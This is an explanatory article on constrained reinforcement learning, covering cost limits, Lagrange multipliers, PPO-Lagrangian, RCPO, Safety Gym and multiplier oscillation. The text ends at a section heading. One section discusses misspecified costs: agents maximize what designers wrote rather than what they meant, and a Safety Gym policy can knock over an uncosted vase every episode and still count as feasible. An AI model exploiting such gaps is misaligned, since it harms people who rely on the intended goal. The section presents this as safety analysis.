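# Constrained reinforcement learning and constraint violations

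## Maximizing reward under a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer also measures one or more costs, such as collisions, energy use or time spent in a forbidden area, and sets a limit on each. The agent's task is to earn as much reward as possible within those limits. Most of the mathematics is older than its use in machine learning. Engineers wanted, for instance, to maximize the traffic through a network while keeping delays under a limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* remains the basic reference. More recently, researchers have used the same framework to train neural networks, usually for safety, with costs that measure the damage an agent does while performing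 the task it is rewarded for.

### The constrained decision problem

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next, and it picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The policy is now often a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs these probabilities. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

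Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return of an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The performance of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy's choices.

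Training also requires a measure of how good a particular state or action is. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. If the expected return from a junction is 6, and turning left there would raise it to 8, turning left has an advantage of 2, and training should make a left turn there more likely.

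A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the same model with costs and limits added. In the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take over from Altman, each cost function C assigns a number to every step, just as the reward does, and comes with a limit d. J_C(π) is the expected discounted total of that cost. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit for every cost function, and the problem is to find the best of the feasible policies:

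maximize J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Costs have their own values and advantages, calculated with the same formulas but with cost in place of reward. Despite the name, a high cost advantage is undesirable. The left turn with a reward advantage of 2 might have a cost advantage of 5, meaning that it brings more reward but also more of what the limit restricts.

Every quantity in this definition is an expectation. The limit d applies to the mean cost over episodes, so a feasible policy can exceed it in a large share of individual episodes. Limiting the cost of each episode or each step is a different, stricter problem.

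Some requirements set a minimum, such as a delivery robot having to complete at least 90% of its trips. The same theory covers these requirements, because changing signs turns a minimum into a cost limit. If q is the quantity that must not fall too low and f is its minimum, then J_q(π) ≥ f is equivalent to −J_q(π) ≤ −f, so the designer uses −q as the cost and −f as the limit. With one trip per episode, a completed trip has a cost of −1 and the limit is −0.9. To avoid negative costs, the designer can instead assign a cost of 1 to each failed trip and set the limit to 0.1. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes the whole theory with minimums instead of limits, without changing its substance.

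### Two policies and a limit of 25

Suppose an agent has only two policies to choose from. Policy A is fast and careless, and earns a reward of 10 in each episode at a cost of 40. Policy B is cautious, and earns 4 at a cost of 10. The cost limit is 25.

Policy A alone breaks the limit, and policy B alone leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. The agent can do better than B by using A in a share p of its episodes and B in the rest. Its mean reward is then 4 + 6p and its mean cost is 10 + 30p. The reward grows with p, and the cost stays within 25 as long as p is at most ½, so the best feasible choice is p = ½. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose the policy, its mean reward is 7 and its mean cost is exactly 25, although each episode costs either 40 or 10.

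An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state. With a cost limit, the best policy may need to choose actions at random, as with the coin in the example. The reason is easiest to see from the method that solves small CMDPs exactly.

When the states and actions are few and the designer knows all the transition probabilities, the trick is to stop searching over policies and to search over visit frequencies. For each state and action, let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The expected reward is then, up to a constant factor, the sum of x(s, a) times the reward for that pair, and the expected cost is a sum of the same form. Both are linear in x. The frequencies cannot be arbitrary, because an agent can only leave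 a state as often as it arrives there. In symbols, if μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′ that might lead to s. These equations are linear as well, and the cost limit adds one linear inequality. The result is a linear program, a type of problem for which fast and reliable solvers have existed for decades. Dividing x(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability π(a|s), which turns the solution back into a policy.

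If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of lecture notes updated in March 2026, states that without a cost limit, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A cost limit cuts through the region and creates new corners, which lie between deterministic policies. In the example, the cut falls halfway along the line from B to A. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that with n constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bound for problems where reward and cost are measured as long-run averages.

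For any policy, including one that remembers the past, there is a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies, and therefore the same mean reward and mean cost. A memoryless policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so the agent does not need to toss its coin at the start of each episode, either. Achiam and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they search only among memoryless policies. The distribution of cost across individual episodes may still differ.

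Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy also depends on where episodes begin. Szepesvári shows this with an example that has two states, left and right, and in which only the first step counts. His example sets a floor, which is rewritten here as a cost limit of zero. On the left, the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or cross, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An episode that starts on the right brings a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If three quarters of the episodes start on the left, the negative costs from the other quarter offset the cost of crossing in one third of them. If every episode starts on the left, the agent cannot cross without exceeding the limit. The policy that is best for the first mix of starting states therefore violates the limit under the second.

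Szepesvári points out that randomized policies raise questions of accountability in some applications, such as when a website chooses at random what to show each customer or a car chooses at random how to drive. But the best deterministic policy can earn far less reward than the best randomized one (4 against 7 in the example), and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

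Linear programming is impractical for most problems of current interest because it needs one unknown for every state-action pair and a complete table of transition probabilities. A walking robot, for example, has continuous joint angles and no such table. For these problems, researchers train a neural network policy on sampled experience. To limit cost, they either penalize it with an adjustable weight (a Lagrange multiplier) or restrict each update to policies that appear to meet the limit.

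### Why a limit and not a penalty

A simpler method is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

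In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make two general arguments against fixed penalties for unsafe behavior. First, designers can't work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behavior, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. A designer may know the acceptable collision rate, say one in ten thousand trips, but the penalty sets how many trips' worth of reward a collision cancels. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

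In the two-policy example, the problem is worse than having to guess the penalty, because no fixed penalty picks out the even mixture, which is the right answer. A scores higher under a small penalty and B under a large one. At a single value in between they tie, and so does every mixture of the two, including mixtures that break the limit. Szepesvári makes this point for CMDPs in general, and treats it as evidence against a strong reading of the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's idea that maximizing a single reward signal can express any goal. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*: a wide class of problems, including constrained ones, cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the state and action and stays fixed over time.

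Some of the better evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier under the requirement that the average probability it gives to one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty values spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none hit the target. A method that adjusted the penalty during training hit the target for 15 of the 20 settings of its own step size. It also reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a working penalty, but they object that every trial requires a complete training run. In another of their experiments, on shrinking a neural network to half its size,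 a systematic search for the penalty took seven runs.

They add that a stated limit makes oversight easier, because others can check it and see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Another argument from Ray and colleagues is that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that beyond some level, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A penalty still rewards reductions past that level, but a limit does not. If the system is safe enough at a cost of 25, policy B gives up reward without making it usefully safer.

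That argument depends on how well the limit is chosen. If the threshold is a guess, lowering the cost well below it may still reduce harm, but the constraint gives the agent no reason to do so. Ramirez and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They think a penalty may be the more natural choice for soft preferences and for proxy measures with no clear threshold, because a hard limit draws a sharper line than the problem contains. The case for constraints is strongest when someone can justify the chosen limit.

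### When the cost itself is wrong

Ray and colleagues describe an older objection to constrained reinforcement learning, that constraints merely move the alignment problem around. Much research on AI safety starts from the observation that people write bad reward functions, so the agent maximizes what the designer wrote down rather than what the designer meant. Constrained reinforcement learning requires the same designer to write cost functions too, and a cost function that leaves out some kind of harm places no limit on that harm.

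They reply that constraints are compatible with learning from human judgments. Researchers who distrust handwritten rewards often learn the reward this way, and the same techniques can learn a cost. They also argue that a cost may be easier to learn and reuse than a reward. Separating what an agent should do from what it should avoid gives the learning algorithm structure to exploit, and prohibitions carry over between jobs. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

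The first part seems right, but it is a modest claim, since a learned cost can be wrong just as a learned reward can. The second part is a conjecture, as Ray and colleagues say. Their experiments use handwritten costs, and they leave combining constraints with learned specifications to future work. The reply therefore shows that constraints need not make the specification problem worse, and gives a plausible reason why they might make it easier. It does not answer the objection in the most important case, where nobody thought to measure the harm.

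### Safety Gym

To compare methods, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that became a common testing ground for constrained reinforcement learning. It has three robots: Point, which turns and moves in a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and is much harder to control. Each robot can be given three tasks: reaching a series of marked positions (Goal), pressing whichever button lights up (Button), or moving a box to a series of targets (Push). The robots perceive their surroundings through simulated sensors, including a form of lidar that reports nearby objects.

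The robot incurs costs through unsafe interactions with hazards (circles on the floor that it should not enter), vases (fragile objects), pillars (fixed obstacles), and gremlins (moving objects), and by pressing the wrong button. In the standard version, the cost is 1 at any step with at least one unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a robot that sits in a hazard for ten steps accumulates a cost of 10. The layout changes at random before every episode so that the agent can't memorize a safe route. Of the 27 standard environments, nine contain no unsafe elements and test plain task performance, while the other 18 come at two levels of clutter.

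Ray and colleagues limited the expected total cost of an episode, without discounting, to 25 for every robot and task, and many later experiments have used the same limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the limit allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. By that measure, policy A in the example, with a cost of 40, would be in unsafe contact in 4% of steps.

The benchmark also illustrates the objection about badly written costs. The easier version of the Goal task includes a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. A policy can therefore knock it over in every episode and still count as feasible.

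Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, software whose maintainers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the collection without it. They kept the three original robots and added others, along with tasks that involve several agents, give the agent only camera images, or limit how fast a robot may run. They also released implementations of 16 algorithms and tested them in 54 environments. The formal problem is still a CMDP, with a reward to maximize and a threshold for each expected cost.

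## Lagrange multipliers as a learned price on violations

Lagrangian methods also penalize cost, but they adjust the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the penalty per unit of cost. It rises while the average cost per episode is above the limit and falls while the average is below. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the basic version as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning.

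### From a limit to a price

The method starts from a formula called the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The bracketed term is the policy's expected cost minus the limit. It lowers the policy's objective by λ for each unit over the limit and raises it by λ for each unit under.

To see how this relates to the constrained problem, imagine an opponent who picks λ after the agent has picked its policy, and who wants L to be as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). An agent that moves first should therefore pick the feasible policy with the highest reward, which is the original problem in another form:

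maximize over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

Lagrangian methods reverse the order of play:

minimize over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of L(π, λ).

In this second version, called the dual problem, the agent knows the price λ when it chooses a policy. Its part of the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. Let g(λ) be the highest score the agent can reach at price λ. At any price, a feasible policy scores at least its own reward, so g(λ) is never below the constrained optimum. Each policy's score is a straight line in λ, and g is the maximum of these lines, so g is convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so small downhill steps lead to the minimum of g. The search over λ has only one unknown per constraint, even if the policy has millions of parameters.

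In the two-policy example, A scores 10 − λ(40 − 25) = 10 − 15λ, and B scores 4 − λ(10 − 25) = 4 + 15λ. At a price of zero, A leads by 10 to 4. Raising the price lowers A's score and raises B's, and they tie at 7 when λ = 0.2. Beyond that, B leads. The lowest value of g is therefore 7, which equals the mean reward of the even mixture, the best feasible choice.

The number 0.2 is also the exchange rate between reward and cost. Replacing B with A adds 6 units of reward and 30 units of cost, or 0.2 units of reward per unit of cost. If the designer raised the limit from 25 to 26, the agent could earn 0.2 more reward.

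### The zero duality gap

The dual problem doesn't always give the right answer. Suppose the agent could not mix A and B, and had to use the same one in every episode. Its best feasible reward would be 4, from B, but the lines for A and B would still cross at 7. The difference of 3 is the duality gap. Mixing removes the gap by making a reward of 7 achievable within the limit.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for any constrained Markov decision process in which rewards and costs at each step are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible, meaning its expected cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The usual theorems of this kind don't apply, because they require a convex problem and expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities.

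Their proof examines how the best achievable reward changes with the limit. Mixing the visit frequencies of the best policies for limits of 20 and 30 in equal parts gives a policy with a cost of at most 25 and a reward halfway between theirs. The best reward at a limit of 25 is therefore at least that high. In the example, the best reward is 6 at a limit of 20, 7 at 25 and 8 at 30. The same argument works for any pair of limits and any proportions, so the best reward is a concave function of the limit, and a classical theorem then rules out a gap.

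The strictly feasible policy, B, limits how large the best multiplier can be. B's cost is 15 units below the limit, so it scores 4 + 15λ. At the best λ no policy scores more than 7, so that λ is at most 3/15, or 0.2. If the limit were 10, B would only just meet it, and every λ from 0.2 upwards would minimize g. If the limit were 9, no policy would be feasible, and g would keep falling without bound as λ rose. During training, an impossible limit would show up as a multiplier that keeps rising.

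The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. Suppose that for any policy, the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. The dual problem for the network then has a value below the true optimum by at most

(R + λ′K) ε / (1 − γ),

where R and K are the largest possible reward and cost in a single step, and λ′ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most R + λ′K, which is one step's worth of reward plus one step's worth of priced cost.

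Such a close approximation is a strong requirement. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, the networks in common use mostly output the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. That is enough for a policy whose actions cluster around one value, but not for a robot that should pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, since the average of those two actions would steer it into the obstacle. This limitation matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning because constrained problems often require such mixtures.

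The method also depends on how well training solves the problem for each value of the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges, and had to avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they used a single step of policy improvement instead, the gap shrank more slowly, although the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. They also tried policies that treated whole blocks of the grid as one location. With the coarsest blocks, the agent learned no successful route.

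### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Training a policy to completion for every value of the multiplier would be far too slow for a large network, so practical methods alternate between improving the policy a little and adjusting the multiplier a little. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard example, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. One iteration works as follows.

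1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and records the reward and cost at every step. The mean total cost of these episodes serves as the estimate of J_C.
2. Two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, supply the baselines for estimating a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for each action taken.
3. The algorithm combines them into a single advantage, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
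4. It updates the policy so that actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one iteration.
5. It sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate.

The left turn from the previous section had a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 5. With a multiplier of 0.2, its combined advantage is (2 − 1)/1.2, or about 0.83, so the update still makes the turn more likely. At 0.4, the reward advantage and the weighted cost advantage cancel out. At 1, the combined advantage is −1.5 and the policy learns to avoid the turn.

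Step 5 moves λ downhill on g. The slope of g at a given λ is d − J_C, where J_C is evaluated for the best policy at that λ, so adding η(J_C − d) to λ moves it towards the minimum. In practice the policy is only partly trained for the current λ, so the slope is approximate. The max stops λ from going below zero, where the agent would be rewarded for causing harm.

Dividing by 1 + λ in step 3 does not change which policy is best for a given λ. Stooke and colleagues introduced the division in their experiments because a large λ otherwise makes the network updates very large, which destabilizes learning. After the division, the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. They are 5/6 and 1/6 at λ = 0.2, and 1/10 and 9/10 at λ = 9.

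SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library of these algorithms, gives a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. Its sample code updates the multiplier before combining the advantages, so the new value already applies to the current batch. With a mean episode cost of 50, the rule in step 5 would raise the multiplier from 0.001 to 0.876 in one update. SafePO instead uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so its first step would be only about 0.035, however far the cost exceeds the limit.

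The multiplier in Stooke and colleagues' experiments responds to the undiscounted total cost of an episode, but the advantages that train the policy usually discount future costs. The policy therefore learns to reduce a slightly different quantity from the one used to adjust the multiplier.

The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If every reward in the two-policy example were ten times as large, the tie would come at λ = 2 instead of 0.2, and a multiplier with the same learning rate would have to move ten times as far. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost part of the update to the same size as the reward part. Learning then proceeded almost identically in a simple Safety Gym task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

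### How RCPO differs

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the agent receives r − λc at each step. A single value network learns the expected total of this combined reward and has to relearn its estimates each time λ changes. PPO-Lagrangian has separate value networks for r and c, so it can apply a new λ immediately by reweighting their estimates. Stooke and colleagues also kept the two separate because their multiplier can change quickly.

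Tessler and colleagues were mainly interested in constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on a robot's average motor torque or on the probability that a rover crashes before reaching its goal. The usual method of training a value network, which builds the value of one state from the value of the next, does not work for every such quantity. RCPO therefore trains the policy on a stand-in, a discounted sum of per-step penalties, and updates the multiplier using the real constraint, measured over whole episodes. The policy may reduce the stand-in without satisfying the real constraint. Their convergence theorem rules this out by assuming that every local minimum of the stand-in satisfies the real constraint. They argue that this assumption is plausible for the torque limit, since a robot that applies no torque minimizes both the stand-in and the average torque.

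### Fixed and learned prices in experiments

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50 on a task called Ant-Circle. The ant earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost for each step it spends more than 3 units to either side of the center. With a weight of 1, the ant maximized reward but accumulated very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

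The jump from one extreme to the other looks like the tie between A and B, but the two-policy example doesn't fully explain it. An ant can earn reward at no cost by running along the parts of the circle inside the permitted strip, so a policy that earns nothing is not the best response to a weight of 5, or to any weight. More likely, the ants got stuck during training. Tessler and colleagues explain that an untrained agent earns little reward, so a large penalty can outweigh everything else early on, and the agent settles into avoiding cost before it has discovered how to do the task. A multiplier that starts near zero gives the agent time to learn to run first.

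The test is limited because Achiam and colleagues tried no values between 1 and 5, and a learned multiplier also has settings to choose. For the learned multiplier, they tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and kept the higher one. A rate that is too low enforces the limit only weakly, while one that is too high makes the agent overcautious. The starting value can matter too. On tasks with a simpler robot, a multiplier that started at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the reward.

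Tessler and colleagues provide a broader comparison, using six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%. The effects of a fixed weight of 0.1 varied widely between robots. The ant stayed under the limit and kept most of its reward (1,012, against 1,313 with no penalty). A two-legged runner called HalfCheetah also stayed under, but its reward fell from 2,990 to about zero. A swimming robot exceeded the limit, at 33%, and still lost most of its reward. RCPO brought three of the six robots under 25% and left the other three slightly over, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. Tessler and colleagues count a result as valid only at or below the limit, so those three fail. Even so, RCPO came close on every robot, and none of the fixed weights did.

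More recently, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave fixed multipliers a fairer test. They trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, then compared the best one for each limit with learned multipliers. On the four navigation tasks, with limits of 10 and 25, the multiplier learned with the standard update brought the average cost closer to the limit than the best fixed one in six of eight cases. It kept the average cost within the limit on all four tasks at 10, but on only one at 25, where the other three finished between 25.4 and 26.7. The best fixed multiplier sometimes left the average cost much further from the limit, as in one task where it was only 4.8 against a limit of 25.

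A cost close to the limit did not always bring a higher reward, and Spoor and colleagues found that no method was consistently best across tasks and limits. The clearest advantage of learning the multiplier is that it saves computing time, since it takes one training run, while the search for a fixed value took 25.

### What the convergence proofs promise

Most proofs that these methods work rely on the policy learning faster than the multiplier, so that the policy has nearly finished adapting to one multiplier value before that value changes noticeably. Spoor and colleagues trace this approach to work by Vivek Borkar in 2005. Both step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's step goes to zero. For example, after k iterations the policy's step might be proportional to 1/k^0.6 and the multiplier's to 1/k. RCPO adds a third speed for the value network,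 which learns faster than the policy.

Under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge to a fixed point, which may be only a local optimum. To show that this point is also feasible, they assume that every local minimum of the expected cost is within the limit, so an agent that keeps reducing its cost cannot get stuck above the limit. Without that assumption, they note, the method may settle on a policy that exceeds the limit, in which case the constraint acts only as a penalty.

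In practice, training runs satisfy these conditions loosely at best. In the torque experiments, Tessler and colleagues reduced the multiplier's learning rate in steps of one part in a billion. Over a million samples, the rate fell by at most 0.1%, so it was effectively constant.

Other proofs concern the average over all the policies that training produces. If training alternates between A and B, the average matches the even mixture, but neither policy is the right answer and A breaks the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. At the best λ, the optimal policy always gets the highest score, but many other policies may tie with it, as all mixtures of A and B do at λ = 0.2. The paper argues that such ties must be common because some deterministic policy gets the highest score at any fixed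 λ, while the constrained optimum is often random. When it is random, the two policies must tie at the best λ.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multiplier keeps updating forever and the agent always uses a best policy for the current multiplier, the agent's long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to the multiplier's learning rate. But if the process stops at an arbitrary iteration, the current policy may not be a good one. They therefore give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training. They tested this with an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

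An alternative is to save every policy produced during training and pick one at random for each episode. With neural networks, this means storing a very large number of them, because averaging their parameters does not average their behavior. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, 2022) gives rates at which the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation shrink during training, with an additional error term if the policy class is restricted. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) classifies an earlier version of this result as a guarantee about the average.

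Guarantees for the final policy alone, which is the one an engineer would deploy, are newer. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu and Lin, 2026) obtains one by adding a small bonus for randomness to the agent's objective and making a similar adjustment for the multiplier. The bonus breaks ties, so in the two-policy example it would make the even mixture the single best choice at λ = 0.2. The paper extends the analysis to linear function approximation, which is still far simpler than the deep networks in Safety Gym.

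None of these results covers every policy produced during training. Achiam and colleagues make this point about primal-dual methods, and their own algorithm, constrained policy optimization, tries to satisfy the constraint at every update. Stooke and colleagues add that the slow multiplier in the proofs is part of the problem, because training may go through many policies whose average cost is over the limit before the multiplier is large enough to have an effect. A faster multiplier would respond sooner but would no longer meet the conditions of the proofs.

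## Why multipliers oscillate and how the swings are damped

A learned multiplier often fails to settle. When cost rises above the limit, the multiplier rises and the policy becomes more cautious. Cost then falls well below the limit, and the multiplier comes down again. Stooke and colleagues saw swings like these, or an overshoot that faded slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Two small calculations show what causes the swings and why a remedy for one kind of swing can fail on the other.

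### Flipping between two policies

In the two-policy example with a cost limit of 25, suppose the agent always uses the best policy for the current multiplier λ, which starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.01. When λ is below 0.2, the best policy is A, whose cost of 40 is 15 over the limit, so each iteration adds 0.15 to λ. When λ is above 0.2, the best policy is B, whose cost of 10 is 15 under the limit, so each iteration subtracts 0.15.

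| Iteration | λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 40 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | A | 40 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | B | 10 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | A | 40 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | B | 10 | −0.15 |

From here on, λ alternates between 0.15 and 0.30, and the policy alternates between A and B. A smaller learning rate brings λ closer to 0.2 but doesn't stop the policy from alternating. At a rate of 0.001, λ ends up moving between 0.195 and 0.21, and the cost still jumps between 40 and 10.

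The cost meets the limit only on average across iterations. Since λ starts at zero and never returns to zero, it equals the learning rate times the total excess cost so far. λ never exceeds 0.30, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the total excess never exceeds 30, and after 100 iterations the average cost is at most 0.3 over the limit. However, the latest policy is equally likely to be A or B.

The flipping comes from the agent's all-or-nothing choice. A bonus for randomness, like Lu and Lin's, softens that choice. If the bonus is the choice's entropy, a measure of its randomness, with a weight of 2, the agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(6 − 30λ)/2)), which falls smoothly as λ rises. With the same learning rate of 0.01, λ then goes 0, 0.136, 0.203, 0.200 and stays there, with a mean cost of 25. The bonus has to be large enough for the learning rate, and at 0.01 the swings return if the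 weight is below about 1.1.

Small experiments support this. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares four methods on one problem. A standard primal-dual method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. A version with an added regularization term, which plays the same role as the bonus, met the constraint but had a slightly lower reward. An "optimistic" version, which extrapolates from the latest change in the violation, also met the constraint and reached the highest reward of the four. In Lu and Lin's experiments, the standard method also kept oscillating, while their own method converged to an optimal policy with no violation.

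### A cycle without friction

A neural network policy changes only a little at each update, so it doesn't usually jump from one extreme to the other. Gradual learning can oscillate too, though, and the simplest case has a single variable. Suppose the agent wants to maximize x subject to x ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1). Let x climb the slope of the Lagrangian, and let λ change in proportion to the excess, at a rate α:

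x′ = 1 − λ,  λ′ = α(x − 1),

where the prime means the rate of change over time. The solution is x = 1 with λ = 1. Now start at x = 1 and λ = 0. The agent is already at the limit, but nothing holds it back, so x rises. It keeps rising until λ reaches 1. At that moment x is at its highest, so λ is growing at its fastest, and by the time x has come back down to 1, λ has reached 2. That is twice the right value, and it drives x below the limit.

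Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives x″ = −α(x − 1), the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The exact solution is

x = 1 + sin(√α t)/√α,  λ = 1 − cos(√α t).

The oscillation never dies out. In each cycle, x overshoots the limit by 1/√α, and λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after x does. Raising α from 1 to 100 speeds up the multiplier and cuts the overshoot from 1 to 0.1, but λ still swings between 0 and 2 and does so ten times as often.

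The two-policy example behaves the same way if the agent gradually changes p, the share of episodes in which it uses A. The reward 4 + 6p and the cost 10 + 30p are both linear in p, so p′ = 6 − 30λ, and p oscillates around ½ unless it reaches 0 or 1. The reward and cost of every CMDP are likewise linear when written in terms of visit frequencies. This linearity produces the ties that cause flipping when the agent jumps to the best policy, and it removes the damping when the agent learns gradually.

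In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the general case. They wanted neural networks to minimize a function f(x) while satisfying g(x) = 0, and combined the equations for x and λ into one. With the multiplier's rate α written out, it is

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0,  where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The matrix A contains the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and it acts as friction. If A is positive definite, so that it resists motion in every direction, the swings die out and the system settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint. In the one-variable problem A is zero, so there is no friction.

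Platt and Barr give an example of each case. In one, the method shortened a flexible loop into a route through a set of cities. The objective was quadratic, so it had curvature, and the method converged without an added penalty. In the other, a network recovered a code from a noisy signal by minimizing a linear objective, and it oscillated without damping. They stopped the oscillation by adding a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough for both problem sizes they tried, and anything from 0.02 to 2 worked.

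Another way to add friction is to let the multiplier respond to changes in x as well as to the accumulated excess:

λ′ = α(x − 1) + βx′.

The equation for x becomes x″ = −α(x − 1) − βx′, where the last term is the friction. Control engineers call the β term proportional because it adds β times the current excess to λ. If β is less than 2√α, x still swings around the limit, but by less each time. At β = 2√α, called critical damping, x returns to the limit as fast as it can without swinging past it. From the same starting point, x still rises above the limit once, by about 0.37/√α instead of 1/√α, and λ peaks at about 1.14 instead of 2. In this problem, a quadratic penalty of strength β moves x in exactly the same way.

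### PID control of the multiplier

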